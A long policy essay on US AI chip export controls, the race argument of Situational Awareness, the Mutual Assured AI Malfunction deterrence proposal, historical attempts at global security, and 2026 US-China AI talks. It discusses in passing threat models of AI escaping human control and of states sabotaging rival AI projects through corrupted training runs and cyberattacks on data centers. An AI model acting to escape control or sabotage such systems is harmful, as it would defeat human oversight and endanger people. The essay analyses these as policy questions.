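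Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar who became President Biden's AI adviser, concluded between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would determine which countries led in AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he attributes this conclusion to research on "scaling laws", which showed that AI models improve steadily as developers train them with more computation. Safety researchers were developing a similar idea called *compute governance*, controlling AI by controlling its hardware. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, they first worried about misuse by anyone, and the focus moved to China around 2021 and 2022.

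The official reason for the controls was military. The Commerce Department said China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Buchanan says this case, which included nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, was enough even for people who doubted that AI would become very powerful.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Hawks in both parties agreed. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's 2025 AI plan, thinks the real purpose of the export controls was economic competition. He called the military rationale "a nice lie" and argued that China's army would get the AI it wanted anyway.

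Safety advocates had two further reasons to support the controls. If American developers were far enough ahead, they could pause to test a dangerous model without a Chinese company overtaking them. Chips could also help enforce an international agreement. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of chips in large data centers, which inspectors could find and count. And a government that controls the supply of chips can offer them to countries that accept limits.

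In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined several of these aims in a strategy he credited to a draft from RAND. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a group of democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democracies, and confront the others with superior armies. This bargain is much less equal than the nuclear treaties with Moscow, which did not require the Soviet Union to change its form of government.

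Restricting chips serves these aims, but they conflict later. A developer that slows down for safety uses up part of the lead that hawks want to keep. Trading chips for an agreement means eventually selling them to China, which anyone worried about the Chinese military would oppose.

### The people and the money

Two institutions outside the administration did most of the early work on the controls. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown, published reports urging the United States and its allies to control both chips and the machines. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote some of these reports while Jason Matheny ran the center.

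By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Former officials describe Chhabra, who worked at the National Security Council, as a key architect of the controls, according to The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Buchanan similarly recalls a small group with strong convictions about computing power, to whom Sullivan gave "a lot of rope" while most of the White House was busy with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Transformer reports that WIRED also traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

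CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that works on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and gave money to RAND. Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

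People from a center funded by a safety-minded foundation proposed these controls, took government jobs and then designed them. The claims that the foundation wanted the controls and that fear of runaway AI motivated their designers are inferences. Transformer writes that such fears partly drove the policy, but also that key officials became much more concerned about human-level AI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls. Buchanan's denial that the policy depended on such fears is plausible, though he now advises Anthropic and has reason to defend his work.

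RAND's role in the 2022 controls is easy to overstate, because Biden had approved them by early that year and Matheny did not leave the White House to run RAND until that summer. RAND's largest AI grants from Open Philanthropy came after that, so they may have affected later policy but not this decision. Matheny's White House job covered technology and national security, so he probably had some role in the controls, but Buchanan and The Wire China do not attribute any particular decision to him.

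Some controls would probably have come without any of these people. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 it used the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. McGuire said this showed that the government had the tools to cut China off. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials feel they had to act quickly. The former CSET scholars probably influenced the focus on AI and the timing most, since few people in government cared about AI before ChatGPT.

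The officials behind the controls held a position in government that resembled that of Perry and Carter, the scholars who ran the Nunn-Lugar program from the Pentagon. Buchanan said "the same people" had written the administration's various AI policies, according to The Cipher Brief (2024). Much of the alliance between safety and security was therefore within a small group of officials, who did not need to persuade separate hawks. But they publicly justified the controls as protection against China, not against AI in general.

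### How the rules worked

The October 2022 rules required a license to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which the government would normally refuse. In *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) expected the rules to deprive China of much of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to impose similar controls on equipment. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan agreed mainly to keep China from developing military AI, but also to avoid a conflict with the United States.

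The Commerce Department scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The first rules restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to other chips and sold the modified version to China as the A800.

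In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Buchanan says he would have used that measure from the start. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores much lower but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | restricted since 2022 |
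| A800 | 5,000 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | allowed until April 2025, then again from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | restricted until Trump agreed to license sales in December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | restricted |

Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent. Makers of chipmaking equipment also did well. One person familiar with their lobbying told The Wire China that the companies had persuaded officials to write narrow rules, which let them keep doing "a ton of business" in China.

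### Trump takes over the controls

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. About 18 close allies could buy chips freely, while roughly 120 other countries faced limits. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have made those models harder to steal. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quoted the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who thought a ban on exports to China made sense but found the limits on the other countries much harder to justify.

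Michael Horowitz, a defense official who worked on the rule, said that the more American chips are abroad, the more of them will probably reach China, but that tight limits could leave markets for Chinese companies to fill. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, worried more about losing the markets. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that former officials and security experts protested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the reversal endangered America's "economic and military edge". In December 2025 Trump agreed to license the H200 as well, for a 25 percent share. The H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's.

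The administration also used export controls as leverage, but not to get a safety agreement. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software to China because China had cut off rare earths, metals that manufacturers need. It lifted the restriction in July after China resumed some sales. Matt Axelrod, who enforced export controls under Biden, pointed out that the United States had always denied using them for economic advantage.

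Many of the experts who might have objected had left. The White House closed the National Security Council directorate that had coordinated the controls, and the Commerce bureau that runs them lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff. One former official compared this to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". Meanwhile Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could make his case directly to the president.

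### Congress tries to take control

By late 2026 Congress was close to writing stricter controls into law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their main terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
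- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the United States.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules.

In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China objected that the chip measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout until he endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of December 5, they were not law.

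Industry groups lobbied hard against the bills. In 2025 Nvidia had helped remove a similar measure from the defense bill, with White House support. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's opposition in 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Anthropic plays both roles in Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers, because it makes a moral argument for the controls and sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Chhabra now directs Anthropic's national security policy.

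The hearing that Scott held on December 3 shows how broad the coalition had become. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott says that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, wants to restrain AI development in the United States too, but she argued for the chip controls by saying that no American of either party wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the country. Scott and Warren could agree because the bills restrict China but not American developers, and treat a chip as safe if China cannot use it.

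The Chip Security Act comes closest to what safety advocates wanted, since an agreement to limit AI would probably depend on knowing where the chips are. But location alone does not show what a chip is doing. China would also be unlikely to trust a tracking system run by the US Commerce Department, so a treaty would need a neutral one.

### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls made chips harder to get. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was his company's main problem. That December, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the most advanced ones.

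Smugglers filled part of the shortage. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang had insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the December hearing he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese developers can also rent chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

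Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. If the CNAS estimate is roughly right, smuggling was a major source of supply, especially since the smuggled chips were often better. Lutnick's figure was a forecast, and Sacks questioned the assumption that China could not make enough chips to export. China had stocked up on equipment to prepare for restrictions, and its imports of chipmaking machines doubled after the controls began, according to ChinaTalk.

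Demand for legal chips has since become harder to interpret. H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s. This could mean that Chinese companies no longer need the chips, or that their government wants them to buy domestic ones. Huang argues that the controls encourage this by giving Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

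The American lead in AI models is much smaller than the lead in chips. In July 2026 Chhabra put it at six to nine months, averaged across models, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these models was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used general benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's usefulness if its developers trained it to do well on such tests.

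These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the lead shrank from nine months to three in half a year. They also compare mostly released models, and companies on both sides may have better unreleased ones. The figures also do not show how large the lead would have been without the controls.

Chhabra said that a five-year advantage in chips produced so little advantage in models partly because Chinese companies practice *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Without distillation, he said, the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months. If so, distillation cut the lead in half, and chip controls cannot stop it, because a company can collect the answers through ordinary user accounts. Chhabra works for a company that is trying to close such accounts and wants tighter controls, so he has an interest in this explanation.

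### Was the time spent on safety?

A developer with a six-month lead can pause for up to six months without falling behind its rival. Even Chhabra's estimate would allow only a short pause, and the controls did not require one. American companies also compete with each other. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, OpenAI and Google could overtake it even without Chinese competition. A lead over China could give the United States time for safety only if something also restrained American companies.

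The Biden administration took one step in that direction with its 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. American companies have done a good deal of safety research since 2022, though there is no evidence that they did it because China lacked chips. They also kept releasing stronger models as quickly as they could.

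Buchanan says that a lead in computing power "buys us time" and is worth "zero points" if the country wastes it. He most stresses using that time to get the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI. He cites the tank as a warning, since Britain and France invented it in the First World War and Germany used it against them in the Second. In his account, the time runs out when a rival puts AI to better military use. A safety advocate would worry more that developers will build something they cannot control, which could happen while the United States is far ahead.

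### The case against the controls, and the case for them

The most serious safety criticism comes from the Cairo Review, which argues that rules that might have kept dangerous AI from terrorists became a campaign against a country whose cooperation any global safety system needs. It argues that China's leading AI companies are mostly civilian, and that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked progress toward international rules. The controls may also make war more likely, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage with chips from there. In 2017 Amodei himself warned that an AI race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

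The record of talks only partly supports this argument. In November 2023, a year after the first controls, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The controls did not prevent all cooperation, but they gave China a lasting grievance, and the governments agreed on little else about AI safety. Neither government is known to have offered to trade access to chips for limits on dangerous models. The critics cannot show that China would have accepted such limits if it had been able to buy chips freely.

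*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) defended the policy soon after it began, arguing that the administration had got its scope and timing right despite some flaws. The best safety argument for the controls is that they preserve options. With fewer chips in China, fewer Chinese companies can probably train frontier models, so an eventual agreement would have fewer parties to monitor. China already wanted to make its own chips before 2022, so selling to it freely might have delayed that effort but would not have ended it. Once China has enough chips of its own, the United States can no longer offer chips in exchange for concessions.

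The controls give China a stronger reason to replace American chips, so their value in a negotiation probably declines each year. The Biden administration treated them as nonnegotiable, and Sullivan still said in 2025 that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Trump was willing to negotiate over them, but he asked for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue.

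## The argument that the United States must win the AI race

Chip controls can help the United States stay ahead of China in AI, but people who worry mainly about dangerous AI need a reason to want that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known reason in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems more capable than people. He thought superintelligence might lead humanity to destroy itself, and that the safest course was for the United States to build it first. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast.

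Aschenbrenner in effect offered safety advocates a bargain. They would support most of the security hawks' program and give up on an early treaty, and the American lead would give them time to make AI safe.

### The case for winning

The argument starts from military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects vast numbers of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. The leading country might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by finding its submarines with better sensors and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones.

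Aschenbrenner also expected China to compete, though many Americans thought chip controls had left it unable to. He argued that China could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance, and that in ten years it had built about as much new electrical capacity as the United States had in total. He thought China could steal any algorithms it lacked, or the finished model.

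He wanted the government to take charge partly because of theft. In his summary of the essay, he complained that AI companies were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He thought no startup could handle superintelligence and predicted that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

The last premise is that a longer lead would make AI development safer. With a lead of two months, American developers would rush ahead for fear of China, but with two years they could stop for six months at a critical point to check that they could control their systems. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that by the time the two governments took the danger seriously, they would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was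 more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret program. He would offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly winning. Under that deal, China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

Aschenbrenner was right that China would compete, but that competition is a problem for his plan. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models roughly three to nine months behind American ones, and by his own reasoning, so short a lead leaves little room for safety. He could reply that the government never secured the laboratories as he urged.

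Officials were more drawn to winning the race than to slowing down. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. It recommended research on how to understand and control AI, but did not recommend pausing development to apply the results.

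### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agreed that AI could reshape the balance of power, but doubted that China would do nothing while the United States took control of the world. Their collaboration was itself an alliance between safety and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, at the time.

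*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that expectation should deter it from trying. Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They might then secretly corrupt a training run, attack data centers or power plants with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb them. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat largely exists already, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments agree on what justifies each level of attack and build data centers far from cities. It also recommends restricting chips and protecting model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

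Safety advocates could like this plan because it might slow both countries without requiring trust. But military and intelligence agencies would control the slowdown, and "safe" would mean that no country could pull ahead. The main difficulty is that deterrence depends on defining thresholds, signaling intentions and watching rival projects, which the paper's own table lists as hard problems. It lists preparing cyberattacks on data centers as easy. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but not whether a data center is training a dangerous model or an ordinary one. Americans would also be unlikely to see an attack that blew up one of their data centers as arms control.

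*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the premise about military power is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, then the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. Racing would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and a government that won might hold more power than a democracy could survive. Aschenbrenner had conceded that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposed a larger lead as the remedy, but China would be most tempted to attack while that lead was growing.

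### Futerman's reply and Sears's ten cases

Futerman responded to *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He mainly argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. It presents China as the threat and the United States and its democratic allies as what needs protecting. If Aschenbrenner had presented superintelligence itself as the threat, China could have been a partner.

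Futerman also doubted that a government in a race would ever use its lead to pause. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and during the Cold War Americans hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. He added that if only a huge government project could build superintelligence, governments could delay it cheaply by not funding one. That argument is weaker now that private companies are spending enormous sums of their own.

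His historical evidence came from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, soon after finishing his dissertation. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, had proposed a security policy that would protect humankind as a whole. The dissertation asked why states so rarely adopt one. Sears compared ten attempts to present a danger as a threat to all people, then studied three of them in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Futerman's summary sorts the cases roughly like this:

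| Succeeded at least partly | Failed, or had not succeeded |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Ozone hole | Global warming |
| Nuclear winter | Climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. There is no world government to act for humanity, so a humanity framing works only if the strongest states accept it. He named three conditions that affect whether they do: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. The humanity framing fails when leaders fear their rival more than they fear the danger.

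Other scholars would classify the cases differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev, 2024) finds that no attempt to present nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to everyone has succeeded so far. The ban on biological weapons is also a doubtful success, given the secret Soviet program.

### Atomic energy and the ozone layer

In 1945 some scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to warn that an arms race would endanger every country. Early the next year State Department advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international agency to own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Inspection would then be simple, because any such plant in national hands would be a violation.

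Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. Baruch had toughened the plan so that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on its veto. On July 1, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested a bomb in the Pacific. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

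Both governments spoke of human survival and proposed terms that protected their own position, as Sears's theory would predict. But a better framing might not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb program in August 1945 and might have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect his country. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear weapons have since become part of how the countries that own them see themselves, which makes them harder to give up.

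Sears's clearest example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this part of the atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that the Vienna Convention of 1985 disappointed many people because it covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. That same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, required governments to halve the main CFCs before the end of the century, and later amendments phased them out.

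But ozone was also an easier problem. A small number of companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes, and no army needed the gases to win a war. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, uses the distinction between "tame" and "wicked" problems to explain why governments acted fast on ozone but have failed on global warming, which scientists had studied for much longer. If the political scientist Marc Levy was right that treating ozone as an ordinary public health issue helped, then ozone, the best success in Sears's list, is evidence for normal regulation at least as much as for a humanity framing. AI resembles ozone in that few companies build the most capable models, but its military value makes it more like atomic energy.

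### How well the reply holds up

Sears counts a case as a failure if states did not respond well enough to reduce the danger. Futerman concluded that because a national framing leads to such failures, it is dangerous by definition. A critic objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and Futerman admitted that he had put it badly. His argument requires the national framing to cause the weak response, but rivalry could cause both, since hostile governments tend to describe a new weapon in national terms and also refuse to limit it. Ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially when the same researcher judges both the framing and the outcome. The partial successes also include a counterexample, since the United States gave up its biological weapons largely for reasons of national interest.

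A more practical objection was that safety advocates had no better ally. In the summer of 2024, some of them expected Trump to return to office and thought only national security experts could persuade Republicans to act on AI. Futerman replied that Republicans care about other things too, and that even if presenting AI as a problem for all humanity was unlikely to work, presenting it as a national one was no less dangerous. Events in 2025 supported the first point, at least in domestic politics.

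Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a problem for Futerman's side. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and that will probably be the most powerful states. Sears had taken the idea that survival justifies exceptional measures from national security and applied it to the whole planet. Hobson and Corry fear that this could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of everyone on Earth in case somebody misuses a dangerous technology. They also point out that a risk is vaguer than a threat. It has no clear end, such as an enemy's surrender, so a government can always find another possible catastrophe to prevent.

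An international agency with power over the world's data centers would also concentrate power, but less than Aschenbrenner's plan, which would concentrate it in a single government. This objection is a reason to give any such agency narrow powers and let weaker countries help run it, rather than a reason to prefer his plan.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody was racing. They also warned that a real race could lead developers to skip precautions, and that winning it would give the winner dangerous power over everyone else.

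In later research, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues examined how American companies used the race as an argument against regulation. A prominent case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security and American competitiveness. Other opponents warned that the bill would help China catch up.

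Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it singled out large, expensive models and ignored how people would use them, so the argument about the AI race may not have been decisive. In March 2025 OpenAI cited China more directly when it asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from state laws and let them train on copyrighted material. The companies may well have believed what they said, but a safety plan costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

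*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, extends the criticism to some AI safety groups. Khlaaf and West argue that these groups and the companies have used a supposed arms race to justify taking more risk. They say vague new tests have displaced the strict methods engineers use for nuclear plants and weapons. In their view, this has made it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable AI, and it allows a system to count as safe because losing to China looks worse than the system's risks.

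Chinese policy documents give limited support to the idea of a race to superintelligence. The government's 2017 AI plan set revenue targets for the industry and a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention both to general-purpose AI and to its risks. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a goal of having AI devices and agents in use across more than 90 percent of the relevant market by 2030. These goals show that China is a serious economic competitor, but they do not describe a crash program to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that American claims about such a race went well beyond the evidence.

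Public documents would not mention a secret program, though, and the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AI at least as capable as people. Aschenbrenner's claim was also conditional, since he expected an all-out Chinese effort once Beijing understood the stakes, and American talk of winning could help bring that about.

### Coalitions without hawks

Some safety advocates have looked for other partners. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would make the country lose its lead over China. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups, and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

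This coalition did not need to mention a foreign enemy, and it conceded nothing to the military. But most of its members wanted to protect children, artists or the powers of the states, and few had a position on superintelligence. They also only had to block a measure, which is easier than passing one. Another attempt to override state laws, through the annual defense bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

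The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, tried a more ambitious version in October 2025, when it published a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This coalition included people with hawkish or military backgrounds without giving them a weapons program in return. The statement was easy to sign partly because it left out the hardest questions, such as who would enforce the ban and what would happen if China ignored it.

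In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people urged countries to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. Two months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs and keeps AI chips where inspectors can monitor them.

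### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

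*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

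*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would contain. In mid-November, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The channel may still be useful. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963 also limited no weapons, but the two countries signed the test ban less than two months later.

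Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump rejected global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

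The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This seems to go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to major military operations. He did not describe any way to check that either country complies.

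In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. That week, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the improved relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

So far the talks fit neither side's theory very well. Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate seriously only after it had clearly lost, but it agreed to talk while its models were months behind. Futerman expected a national framing to prevent cooperation, but Bessent pursued both at once. A limit that required one of the countries to give something up would be a harder test, and neither has accepted one. They also do not appear to have announced the separate round of the dialogue due in November. Trump and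 Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

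## AI safety institutes become security institutes

Any agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI would require testing the models. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government AI Safety Institute to do such testing. Both governments dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, when Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

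The new names are a poor guide to what happened next. The British institute still studies how AI systems get out of control. The American center has stopped publishing its research, and the NSA now decides which American models need special handling.

### What the institutes were for

Safety advocates wanted someone outside the companies to test powerful models before release. Security agencies knew things the testers needed, such as how people build weapons and break into networks, so the two sides worked together from the start. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned about "God-like AI". Its advisers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher in *alignment*, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency,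 also advised it.

The taskforce became the institute that November. Its stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government's announcement listed risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely.

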